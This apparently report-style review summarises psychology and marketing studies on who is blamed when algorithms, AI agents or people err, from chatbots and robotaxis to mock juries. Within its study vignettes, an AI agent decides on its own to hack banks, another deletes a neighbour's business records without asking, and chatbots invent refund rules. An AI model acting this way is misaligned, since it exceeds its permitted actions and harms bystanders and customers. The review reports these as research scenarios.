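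Mind perception does not predict this reversal. If a subjective task made people see more mind in an algorithm, they might judge its error as harshly as a person's, but they would have no reason to judge it more harshly. A simpler explanation is that people think a university should not let software rate applicants' kindness, and blame the university for doing so. Similar disapproval could explain some of the other results. For example, people may find it silly or evasive for an investment firm to call its software Charles.

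The fashion experiment does not fit well with the university one. Choosing clothes to suit someone's personality is surely a subjective task, and Srinivasan and Abi list it as one. Yet customers who only filled in a form rated the retailer 0.45 points higher after an algorithm's bad choices than after a person's. The leniency disappeared only when customers could see how the clothes would look and choose them together with the stylist. So a subjective task does not always remove the leniency, and perhaps it depends on whether people find the use of software acceptable. Many shoppers are used to recommendations from an algorithm, but few applicants expect one to judge their character.

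There is little evidence that the changes made the algorithms seem more human. Participants rated how much a human had caused the error on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.26 for the algorithm named Charles and 4.15 for the anonymous one. It was 4.79 for the learning algorithm and 4.49 for the ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. Srinivasan and Abi did not measure perceived agency in any of these four experiments.

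Other researchers have also found that people judge human-like machines more harshly, sometimes for other reasons. Choi, Mattila and Bolton found in *To Err Is Human(-oid)* (2021) that customers were more dissatisfied when a humanoid robot handled a service badly than when a less human-looking one did, because they had expected warmth from the humanoid and did not get it. In *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, De Freitas (2025) lists harsher judgement of humanised AI among five attitudes that shape how consumers react to failures.

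### How solid the main finding is

In all ten experiments, people judged or treated the firm better after an ordinary algorithm's error than after a person's in at least one version of the story. But the effects are small, and some only just pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The p-value was 4.4% for the Fiat Chrysler recall and 4.3% for the university's test scores. If the true effects were as large as the measured ones, ten experiments of these sizes would all reach significance only about 3% of the time, so the true effects are probably smaller. Srinivasan and Abi preregistered four of the ten experiments, publicly fixing the analysis in advance.

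The tenth experiment reused the Fiat Chrysler recall, but this time the company also announced closer supervision, by managers for some participants and by technology for others. With these announcements, the algorithm's firm lost its overall advantage, as brand attitude averaged 4.42 after the algorithm's error and 4.39 after the employees'. The algorithm's firm was still rated better when the company promised technological supervision, but worse when it promised supervision by managers.

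Participants were also unsure that a machine had made the error. In the stories in which an algorithm was at fault, their average ratings of how far a human had caused the error ranged from 4.15 to 5.81 on the seven-point scale, always above the midpoint. This is reasonable, because people write and supervise algorithms. The experiments therefore compared an error by people with an error by people using software, and it is unclear whether a more autonomous agent would get more leniency or less.

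The experiments often compared algorithms with people whose role differs from a call-centre worker's. In the Covid-19 and typing experiments, the company's managers were at fault, and in several others it was "employees" in general. Managers represent a firm more than a single worker does, so blaming them comes close to blaming the brand. Some of the apparent leniency towards algorithms may therefore be harshness towards management. A test with a single named call-centre worker might find a smaller gap.

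Several of the firms were also invented, so participants had no history with them, whereas a regular customer of a real airline can weigh one bad answer against other flights. Except for the students who lost their typing, participants learned about somebody else's misfortune from a short news item. Their position was close to that of the public hearing about Moffatt's refund, but not to Moffatt's own. Srinivasan and Abi did not study repeated errors or disasters with many deaths, and they expected people to react extremely negatively to such disasters whether a person or a machine had caused them.

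### Telling other people

Huang and Philp's experiments on word of mouth also found leniency towards AI, for a different reason. In one, participants imagined that "The Travel Master", either a human employee or an AI system, had helped them plan a week's tour of China that turned out to be a disaster. They rated their willingness to speak badly of the company from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.41 after the AI's failure and 6.18 after the employee's. The gap was about as large for a disappointing investment portfolio (4.21 against 4.93) and somewhat smaller for a bad meal plan (4.27 against 4.83). Each comparison involved 115 to 123 people.

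Another experiment, with 198 people, added trips that went well. After a failed trip, the score was 4.37 for the AI and 5.20 for the employee (d of about 0.6). After a successful trip, hardly anyone wanted to criticise the company in either case, so the difference appeared only after failures.

Huang and Philp argue that customers feel connected to an AI that works from their own past choices, so criticising it would be a little like criticising themselves. In their last experiment, 205 people read about an AI that planned trips using either the customer's own history or other customers' data. After a failure, willingness to criticise the company was 4.32 with the customer's own data and 5.21 with other people's. Participants felt more connected to the personalised AI, but only in that they disagreed less strongly with statements such as "I feel personally connected to the AI robot", with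 an average of 2.45 out of 7, against 1.74 for the other AI.

This last experiment suggests a different reading of the earlier ones. In those, the AI always worked from the customer's history and the employee relied on professional expertise, so both the provider and the basis of the service differed. When the AI used other people's data instead, it scored 5.21, almost the same as the employee's 5.20 in the previous experiment. Perhaps, then, people judge a brand less harshly after a failure of personalised service, whoever provides it. A human travel agent who had booked a customer's holidays for twenty years might get the same leniency. An airline's chatbot that looks up a refund rule does not draw on the customer's tastes, so on this reading customers would not be as lenient after its failure.

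Whether an AI system learns also affects brand attitude and word of mouth differently. In the Twitter experiment, people judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm learned from past data. In Huang and Philp's experiment, people were less inclined to complain when the AI learned from their own data. These reactions may depend more on whose data the system uses than on whether it learns.

### Customers who prefer people and customers who prefer things

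The average can also hide opposite reactions. In the conference paper *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis*, Malika and Maheswaran (2026) gave 470 people a press release that blamed a car defect on either a human engineer or a computer algorithm. They also measured whether each participant was oriented more towards people or towards things. Person-oriented participants rated the brand lower when the engineer was at fault, while thing-oriented participants rated it lower when the algorithm was.

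The abstract reports no averages, only that the pattern fitted the hypotheses, so the strength of the effect is unclear. If the effect holds up, the result of any experiment that ignores the distinction would depend on its mix of the two types. A sample with equal numbers of each type and equal but opposite effects would show no difference between human and machine. A firm selling to engineers would also face less leniency for its software's errors than a firm selling to nurses, if engineers are more thing-oriented.

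Some results go the other way. *When Influencers Are Wrong* (Au, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, found that when a product failed, people often blamed the brand more if an AI influencer had promoted it than if a human one had. When the product succeeded, the brand got similar credit in both cases. This is weak evidence about service agents, because an influencer recommends a product and does not handle the customer's booking. Kuanr and colleagues' experiments on brand avoidance are stronger evidence of the same pattern, because they did concern bookings.

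### Whether a conversational AI agent can expect leniency

A modern AI customer-service agent often has all four features that removed the leniency in Srinivasan and Abi's experiments: it has a name, runs on a model that learned from data, talks with the customer, and sometimes has to exercise judgement. Customers may therefore judge its mistakes as harshly as an employee's, but none of the 2021 experiments used such an agent, and each step of this inference is open to question.

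Each feature has to remove the leniency reliably, but the evidence is one experiment per feature, and in the fashion experiment a subjective task did not remove it. The evidence is strongest for human-like features, since findings by De Freitas and by Choi, Mattila and Bolton point the same way.

The agent also has to have the four features. Any chatbot built on a language model has two of them, learning and conversation. The firm chooses whether to give it a name and a personality. Whether the task is subjective depends on what the customer asks, and a question about a refund deadline is objective. An airline's agent may therefore have only two of the four features when it answers the questions that matter most to the airline.

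The features must also work the same way together as they do separately. Srinivasan and Abi never combined two of them on purpose. If they all work by making the machine seem more like a person, combining them should at most lead people to judge it as they would a person. If they work by making people doubt that the firm should have used a machine at all, their effects could add up to a harsher judgment than a person would receive.

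Finally, for these results to hold today, people have to see AI as participants saw algorithms with these features around 2020. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers had to add a sentence explaining that machine-learning algorithms learn from past data. Few readers would need this explanation now, and many may assume it whenever they read "AI". Customers may now rarely think of AI as an anonymous algorithm that doesn't learn, the kind that got the most leniency. On the other hand, people now know from experience that chatbots make mistakes, which could make them more tolerant. The machine's degree of agency also seems to matter. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with 162 people in which the balance of blame between an AI and a human depended strongly on the AI's agency.

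If all four steps hold, an AI agent's error should damage a firm's brand about as much as an employee's, and more where customers think the task needs a person. The best test so far is *When AI Fails*, the 2026 paper on the travel trade. In it, either a generative AI system or a travel agency worker asks customers about their dates, budget and interests, then sends them a plan. The AI has no name, but it learns and interacts, and travel plans are partly a matter of taste.

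The leniency persisted, although it should have disappeared if the inference were right. In the first experiment, with 232 Americans, when the plan's museum visits and outdoor dinner fell through, people were more loyal to the agency if an AI had made the plan. When everything went well, they were more loyal if a person had made it. The reported test statistics imply that each difference was about half a standard deviation.

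The second experiment, with 225 people, compared an ordinary mistake with a hallucination, a language model's plausible invention. In the ordinary mistake, the museum was closed at that time of year, and the agent had not mentioned that the restaurant required a booking. In the hallucination, the museum did not exist, and the restaurant had no outdoor tables. Participants thought both outcomes about equally bad. They were more loyal to the agency with the AI after an ordinary mistake, but to the one with the human after a hallucination. Averaged over both kinds of failure, loyalty was about equal for AI and human, so the two opposing effects must have been about the same size, roughly 0.4 standard deviations each. The pattern was similar for willingness to recommend the agency, and weaker for willingness to criticise it.

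The comparison with human travel agents is a little strange because, as the paper notes, they rarely recommend museums that do not exist. The harsher reaction to AI inventions is consistent with *Who's Sorry Now*, in which people trusted a chatbot less after a hallucination than after a plain factual error, although that experiment had no human for comparison. Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund procedure that the airline did not have, which customers probably see as closer to recommending a museum that does not exist than one that has closed.

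Kuanr and colleagues' results are still hard to reconcile with these. Wanting to avoid a brand is close to the opposite of loyalty, so different measures do not explain the conflict as easily as they do for word of mouth. The difference in tasks may explain it. Losing a doctor's appointment is a failure at something people expect software to do perfectly, while a holiday plan leaves more room for error. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of task with the same agent.

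The travel experiments suggest that a firm would need to count an AI agent's inventions separately from its other errors. If the experiments' two effects on loyalty were the same for real customers, an AI agent's errors would on average do the firm less harm than a person's, as long as fewer than half of the errors that customers noticed were inventions. Firms that track only an overall error rate would not know whether the share was below half.

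## Who is blamed: the machine, its user, the deployer or the developer

How much an error hurts a firm depends partly on whom people blame for it. Passengers misled by an airline's chatbot could blame the airline, the chatbot, its developer, themselves or an employee who should have checked its answers. Psychologists have studied this kind of choice mostly through car crashes, because they can present the same accident with a human or an automated driver. These experiments help to explain why people blame the machine more in some cases and the person more in others, although a fatal crash is far graver than being told the wrong refund rule, and its victim is often a passer-by who never dealt with the firm.

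### Two drivers in one car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver, who steers, and a standby driver, who watches and can take over. Either can be a person or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, roughly, the machine steers while a person watches, and Toyota's Guardian system is roughly the reverse. In some scenarios, the main driver is on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the standby driver does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how far it had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. They also pooled ratings of the car with ratings of the company that designed it, which were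 similar.

When only the standby driver erred, people blamed it about 60 points more than the driver that had done nothing wrong, and it made little difference which of them was the machine. When both drivers failed, people blamed the person more than the machine, by 17 points in each of the first two studies. Having a person involved also reduced the blame on the machine. In the first study, with 786 people, the machine's blame rating was 68 when machines did both jobs, 57 when it steered and a person watched, and 53 when a person steered and it watched. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so they could blame the person more without blaming the machine less.

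The gap was much smaller in the largest and most representative study. People blamed the person 11 points more when the stories looked like newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points more when the polling firm YouGov repeated that study with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be lenient with carmakers when a human driver also erred. Their results point in that direction, but the YouGov result suggests that the carmakers' advantage would be slight.

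Other researchers have found the reverse. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study in which people were more likely to blame a semi-autonomous car's automation and its manufacturer than the driver supervising it. The wording of such scenarios may matter. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that in one similar experiment, Liu and Du called the car's failure a "malfunction" and the driver's "inattentiveness". A malfunction sounds like a defect that should have been caught at the factory, while inattentiveness is a lapse anyone could have.

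### The same crash with a different driver

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 206 people in the UK to imagine riding in a vehicle when a child runs out between parked cars or pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped bus. Half read that an advanced autonomous system was driving and half that an experienced person was. The stories were otherwise the same, and both drivers had an impeccable safety record. Each story ended in a near miss, a collision without injuries or a collision with injuries, and participants rated the driver's blame on an 11-point scale.

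People blamed the autonomous system more than the human in five of the six stories, but blamed the human driver more in the bus story. Overall, they blamed the system more only after a collision, not after a near miss, although the driving was the same.

The researchers suspected that people judge each driver by what they think it is good at. They would then blame a machine more for failing to react quickly, and a human more for failing to read a situation. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested this by varying the warning signs before a pedestrian stepped into the road. The pedestrian had either been facing the road and looking both ways or facing away from it, and the stopped vehicle was either a bus, whose passengers often cross the road after getting off, or a lorry. People tended to blame the human driver more when the signs were strong and the machine more when they were weak.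 This fits the explanation, but the effect was small and only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.032).

People who had distrusted self-driving cars before the experiment trusted the car less after the incident (correlations of about 0.6), but they did not blame it noticeably more. Blame seemed to depend on the details of each case. If so, a firm that raises general trust in its technology probably won't be blamed much less when something goes wrong.

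### Imagining that it had gone otherwise

Counterfactual thinking is imagining how an event would have turned out if someone had acted differently. It is easier when the act was unusual, because people can mentally replace it with the normal one, and they tend to judge more harshly when they can. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), a follow-up from the Cardiff group, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues applied this idea to discretionary manoeuvres, such as crossing the centre line to avoid a pedestrian or pass a tow truck. They expected people to find improvisation stranger in a machine than in a person, and so to blame the machine more when it went wrong.

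The first experiment, with 129 people, used broken lines, which British drivers may cross if it is safe. People blamed the autonomous car more than the human driver in emergencies, but not when the manoeuvre was for convenience. The second experiment, with 152 people, used solid lines, which were illegal to cross. People blamed the autonomous car more in both situations, with an average rating of 4.54 against 3.86 for the human driver on a scale from 0 to 10.

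People blamed the autonomous car more both for crossing the solid line and, in the third experiment with 171 people, for staying in its lane. The belief that machines should stick to rules cannot explain both results, because it predicts that people would go easier on a machine that keeps them. The experiments also could not show whether people think of alternatives more readily when a machine is driving, because every story spelled out what would have happened otherwise.

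De Freitas and colleagues tested counterfactual thinking in crashes that somebody else caused. Participants judged the firm behind a self-driving car more liable for the damage than the maker or human driver of an ordinary car, though neither car was at fault. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car attracts attention, and people who are thinking about it readily imagine ways it could have avoided the crash. This could matter a good deal for robotaxi firms. In the crash that led to the suspension of Cruise's service in San Francisco in 2023, a human driver had hit the pedestrian first.

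Legal training does not seem to remove the harsher view of machines. Judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) considered the same injury more serious when an autonomous vehicle caused it than when a human-driven one did.

### Why the crash studies disagree

The clearest difference between these studies is who had control. In the two-driver stories, a person could have prevented the death and did not, and this drew blame away from the machine. In the Cardiff stories, the reader was only a passenger, so only the machine and the other people on the road could be blamed. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people rated how much five parties were to blame after a vehicle hit a pedestrian. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government.

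Blame does not depend on control alone. Zhai, in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, found that people in China and South Korea still hold the occupants of driverless cars responsible for accidents. They did not think the occupants had more control over the driving, but they did expect them to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car. On this view, people are responsible for choosing to hand a task to a machine, and the same could apply to a company that uses one to serve its customers.

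The studies also lead people to judge the driver by different standards. The bus story encourages readers to ask whether a good human driver would have seen the danger coming, while the story of the child between parked cars encourages them to apply a higher standard, that a computer should have braked in time. De Freitas's participants seem to have compared the car with one that avoids every collision, including those that other drivers cause.

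Participants in different studies also judged different parties. The Cardiff participants rated "the autonomous system", and a high score for a computer does not show who they think should pay. The study of 396 people covered five parties, including the manufacturer but not a company that runs the vehicles as a service. An airline that uses a chatbot is comparable to that company, so most of the crash evidence is more relevant to developers than to deployers.

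### When an AI agent follows instructions

The same questions arise with AI agents, which may carry out a task in ways nobody asked for. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado studied these questions with a story in which a bank hack costs people money. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the means, and in some versions they swapped the roles of the person and the AI. Participants rated each one's blame from 0 to 100.

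| Story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks AI to make money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells person to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks person to make money, person decides to hack | 94 | 25 |

People mostly blamed whoever decided to break the law. When either the human or the AI ordered the other to hack, people blamed the human more. The second and last rows are the closest this study comes to comparing the same mistake by a human and by an AI agent. A human hacker got 94 points of blame and an AI hacker got 74. Whoever had only asked for money got 50 points if human and 25 if AI. So having an AI do the hacking moved some blame from the hacker to the one who asked for money, although the AI still got more.

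Carro and Lagnado then added the developer. In one version, the company knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, it had skipped the tests. People judged the company about equally in both. Adding the developer left ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had decided to hack. Describing the AI as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, had a similar effect, with the user's blame falling from 50 to 28.

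The researchers conclude that adding a human actor affects judgements only of other human actors. But splitting the AI in two added no human, and the user's blame still fell. Perhaps any extra detail about the machinery makes the user's role seem smaller. The comparison is also weakened because participants were not randomly assigned to the stories. Those who read about the developer or the two-part AI came from later samples and were about eight years older on average than the original sample.

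These stories have a user and a developer but no deployer. An airline that tells its agent to settle complaints and leaves the method to the software is roughly in the position of the user in the second row of the table. If people judged the airline the same way, they would blame the agent more than the airline for a refund rule the agent invented. But the user in the story was an ordinary person with an innocent request, and people may expect a company to supervise its own software more closely.

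### Employees who work beside an AI

Many firms pair the agent with an employee who, for example, approves refunds or takes over difficult conversations. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied whom people hold responsible when such a pair gets something wrong. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, used a story in which a team of two at a bank handles loan applications. An audit finds that the team discriminated against applicants, lent people more than they could repay, or misfiled documents, but the story doesn't reveal which member did it. For half of the participants the second member was an AI system, and for the other half it was a human colleague. Participants moved a slider between the two members to show who was responsible.

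Participants who judged a stranger gave the employee about 65 out of 100 responsibility points when the employee's partner was an AI, and between 51 and 55 when the partner was a person. Participants who imagined being the employee also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, giving themselves 48 points versus 41 in one study, 59 versus 48 in another and 56 versus 45 in a third. The severity of the error made no significant difference. People usually prefer to pass on responsibility, so it is odd that they accepted more of it for a mistake that may not have been theirs.

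Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to autonomy, the freedom to decide how to act. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a colleague would, so the employee seemed more able to have decided otherwise. In the study that measured autonomy, it accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the shift appeared in all four.

In the hacking experiment, the AI got most of the blame, but readers there knew that it had chosen the means. In the bank case they did not know who had made the decision, and they seem to have assumed that the person decides and the software assists. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator in such arrangements a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

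The slider divided blame only between the two team members, so participants could not blame the bank for buying a poor system or giving the employee too little time to check it. The shift in blame may not help the deployer, because an employee is part of the firm, and in Srinivasan and Abi's experiments people thought less of a brand after a person's error than after an algorithm's. A firm that adds a human reviewer may therefore prevent some errors but be judged more harshly for the rest.

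### A mock jury

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examines how people divide fault when they can also blame the machine. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each of them two of four invented civil cases. In every case, a victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the person who had used an AI system and Z Inc., the company that had developed and deployed it. Participants first learned that legal fault means a careless act that could foreseeably cause such harm and without which the harm would probably not have happened.

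Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Next, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. The table also gives the shares that the researchers had written each case to suggest for this second round.

| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault | Shares the case was meant to suggest (victim / deployer / user) |
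|---|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI. A scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband | 16% | 20 / 0 / 80 |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passes an AI's diet to a friend and recommends fasting as well. The friend ignores the AI's warning about kidney disease | 10% | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel. The company trains its AI on it, and the AI reproduces parts for strangers | 40% | 10 / 45 / 45 |
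| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his website. It deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server without asking | 37% | 50 / 25 / 25 |

Participants assigned some fault to the AI system in 25% of all answers, and 36% of participants did so in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the two cases where the company's product had contributed to the harm. When they blamed it, its share of the fault ranged from 2% to 100%.

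Participants' explanations reflected two different ideas of what the AI is. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and Z Inc. none, reasoning that the company had no direct part in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. People who blamed the AI more were only slightly more likely to see a mind in the AI systems they use every day (correlations of about 0.1), which gives little support to the idea that blame for machines depends on perceived mind.

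When the AI was not among the parties that could be blamed, the average shares in the kidnapping and manuscript cases were close to the intended ones. The victim got 64% instead of 50% in the diet case, and 41% in the data case. The share assigned to the deployer, Z Inc., depended heavily on the case. The researchers report this share for roughly 50 second-round answers per case. Of these, 85% gave Z Inc. no fault for the kidnapping scam and 91% gave it none for the diet. Z Inc. got between 25% and 50% of the fault in 62% of the answers on the manuscript and 54% of those on the lost data.

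### Blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues focused on where the AI's share of the blame went. One could argue that the deployer should take all of it, as an employer does for an employee's fault. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where part of the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead. For example, three participants who judged the manuscript case all began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, but their later allocations differed.

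| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 | |
| Second round, participant A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – | 0 |
| Second round, participant B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – | 8 |
| Second round, participant C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – | 25 |

The leakage is the AI's old share minus whatever the deployer gained:

leakage = 15 − (deployer's new share − 40).

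Participant A moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so nothing leaked. Participant B moved 7, and the other 8 leaked. Participant C took 10 points away from the deployer, so the leakage was 15 + 10 = 25, more than the AI's whole share.

Participant B may not have meant to let the deployer off at all. Without the AI, the remaining 85 points have to grow to 100. If every share grows in proportion, each is divided by 0.85, which gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. These match participant B's answers after rounding. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measure leakage against these proportional shares. By this measure, participant B's leakage is zero and participant C's is about 17, because C gives the deployer 30 points instead of 47.

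If each defendant pays only for its own share of the $100,000, Z Inc. owes $55,000 under participant A's division, $47,000 under B's and $30,000 under C's. Under C's division, the victim can recover no more than $75,000 from both defendants together, even though the victim's conduct did not change between the rounds.

Of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault, 71 (73%) showed leakage by the stricter measure. The leakage went only to the victim in 23 answers, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 answers (27%) showed leakage. The 27% figure seems the better guide to how people regard the deployer, because the 73% figure counts everyone who did what participant B did.

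Even the 27% may be too high. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group that answered twice without being told this. People who reconsider a hard case often change their numbers a little, and any noticeable rise in blame for the victim or the user counted as leakage. Participants saw their earlier answers, so forgetting can't explain the rises, but second thoughts could.

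In a last round, some participants learned about legal rules under which a small change in the shares of fault can greatly change the payment, such as a rule that pays nothing to a victim who is half at fault. They could see the resulting payments as they typed. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who had learned only about rules without thresholds. So participants seem to have judged fault largely without regard to the money.

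The victims in the study were bystanders or friends of the person who used the AI. With a service agent such as an airline's chatbot, the passenger is both the user and the victim, so any blame that shifted from the airline to either would fall on the passenger.

### Relief for the deployer, or blame on top

Whether blaming the machine takes blame off the deployer depends partly on how researchers ask. As in Joo's study, blaming the machine can reduce the blame on the firm when people divide a fixed total, as the mock jurors did, but it need not when they rate each party separately. Angry customers don't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, so separate ratings are probably closer to what a brand faces, while divided shares are probably closer to what a court does.

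In the studies that used separate ratings, blame on the machine mostly added to the blame on others instead of replacing it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI about as much whether or not there was also a developer to blame. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Shank and DeSanti in which stories of moral violations led people to see more wrong in the AI's conduct, but not in the conduct of the organisation, the programmers or the users. People therefore did not blame the firm more when they blamed the AI more, but there is no sign that they excused the firm either. In Schepers and co-authors' hotel and restaurant experiments, people blamed the firm for what they did not blame on the robot. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Valerie Hans's research on real jurors, who held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

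When people have to divide the blame, including an AI reduces the deployer's share, but not by much. Three quarters of the mock jurors' answers assigned the AI no blame, so it didn't reduce anyone else's. In the rest, once the AI was taken off the list, the deployer usually got back at least roughly its proportional part of the AI's share. One participant who reassigned all of that share wrote that "its creator should bear the burden". The deployer's blame stayed lower among the minority who, like participant C, moved the fault to the victim or the user.

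Another person's mistake seems to protect a firm better than the machine does. In Awad and colleagues' experiments, the car and its maker got less blame when a human driver had also failed, even when blame was rated on separate scales. A mistake by an airline's own staff cannot reduce its blame much, because the mistake is also the airline's, but a mistake by a customer who should have known better could. The tribunal did not accept that Moffatt should have checked one part of the website against another, but in 13 of the 95 mock-jury answers, fault shifted to the victim even by the proportional measure.

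## When one AI's failure lowers trust in others

People blame a chatbot's false answer on someone who had a part in it, even if only the customer who believed it, but their distrust can spread to firms that had no part in it. If passengers conclude from one airline's mistake that chatbots in general are unreliable, an airline whose chatbot has never misled anyone is harmed too. The firm at fault also has less reason to prevent a failure if other firms bear much of the harm.

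### From Arkansas to Kentucky

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 preregistered studies of failures in public services, with 3,724 participants. They adapted real news articles so that either an algorithm or a person was at fault. In one, a recalculation cuts the home care of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, and the second group rated a person working for Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

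A representative sample of 300 Americans gave similar answers after reading an article about British welfare payments (4.81 for an algorithm against 4.30 for a person). So did 202 people with a background in computing or high tech, after an article about false accusations of benefit fraud in Michigan (5.30 against 4.78). The effect size d was roughly 0.35 in both studies and ranged from 0.32 to 0.99 in the others. Longoni and colleagues call this greater tendency to generalise from algorithms "algorithmic transference".

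This loss of trust in other AIs differs from algorithm aversion, which concerns trust in the adviser that erred. Kentucky's algorithm had not erred, and participants knew only that it was an algorithm.

However, every participant read about a failure, so the studies do not show what participants thought of such algorithms beforehand. If they already expected software to handle disability claims worse than a clerk would, the ratings would differ without any spillover. But if they expected software to do better, the true spillover is larger than the half point. Some of the human versions are also hard to believe. In the British article, a single "poorly trained" person miscalculates benefits and drives claimants into hunger and debt. Readers may have seen this person as an unusual case, which would give them little reason to worry about a clerk in another country.

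### Why one algorithm seems like another

Longoni and colleagues explain the effect by a familiar finding in social psychology, that people see groups they do not belong to as more uniform than their own. They told 502 participants that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, then told some that Michigan's algorithm had got most of its calculations wrong and others that a Michigan employee had. Participants expected Arkansas's algorithm to err more than its employee (5.44 against 4.77) and rated algorithms doing such work as more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46). The researchers estimate that perceived similarity accounts for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. However, participants rated similarity after making their predictions, so some may have chosen ratings that justified them. Knowledge did not seem to matter, since people who did well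 on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as people who did badly.

Three further studies changed what people read or whom they judged. Participants again rated how likely the next algorithm, person or brand was to fail.

| Study | Another algorithm | Another person | The variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied systems (403 people) | 5.28 | 4.39 | Algorithm, after a note that states' algorithms have very little in common: 4.64 |
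| Human oversight (304) | 5.39 | 4.60 | Algorithm that assists a person, who makes the final decision: 4.30 |
| Brand scandal (299) | 5.14 | 4.46 | Another brand, after a brand's scandal: 4.21 |

The note about varied systems removed most of the gap. The remaining difference (4.64 for the algorithm against 4.45 for a person presented with the same note) was within chance. This result is the best answer to the worry about the missing baseline, because people who simply disliked algorithms should still have rated the algorithm worse. But the note came close to telling participants not to generalise, by stating that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group.

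The result for oversight is easier to explain without any theory of groups. Michigan's failed algorithm had decided alone, while a person would check Ohio's, so participants may just have thought that checking helps.

The brand study bears most directly on firms. When an algorithm failed, participants expected another algorithm to repeat the failure more than they expected another brand to repeat a brand's failure. They thought the brand's decisions were made mostly by people. So a headline that an airline's chatbot misled a passenger might lower trust in other airlines' chatbots more than a headline that the airline misled a passenger would lower trust in other airlines. A scandal at one brand does sometimes hurt another. Longoni and colleagues cite research suggesting that a scandal about Burger King's meat would also lower opinions of Wendy's, because both are typical hamburger chains.

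Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. Their four experiments suggest that people generalise more from AI errors because AI seems inflexible and unable to learn. That belief explains well why people expect the same system to err again. It explains why they expect errors from a different system only if they also think all AI shares these limits, which brings back some version of the idea that AI systems are all alike. The two explanations still suggest different remedies for a firm whose own AI has not failed. The firm should show that its system is different if the problem is perceived similarity, or that its system improves if the problem is a perceived inability to learn.

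People may also be right to generalise when two firms' systems share a model, as the same faults could show up in two airlines' chatbots that run on one developer's model. By contrast, Longoni and colleagues note that American agencies buy their systems from various contractors or build their own, so one agency's faults are poor evidence about another's.

### Staying away

In three of the studies, participants also rated how likely they would be to apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to handle it. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, the average for disability benefits was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. The corresponding averages were 3.97 and 2.93 for family benefits, and 4.36 and 3.56 for help with consumer complaints.

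By the researchers' mediation estimates, expecting the next algorithm to fail accounts for only 24% to 30% of each difference. It also accounts for about a quarter of the difference in a study on policing. In that study, trust in Rhode Island's police averaged 2.52 if they used an algorithm like one that had failed in Pennsylvania, and 4.02 if they used a person. The rest of these differences may come from reluctance to let software decide about matters such as disability payments or child abuse, which people might have felt without reading about any failure.

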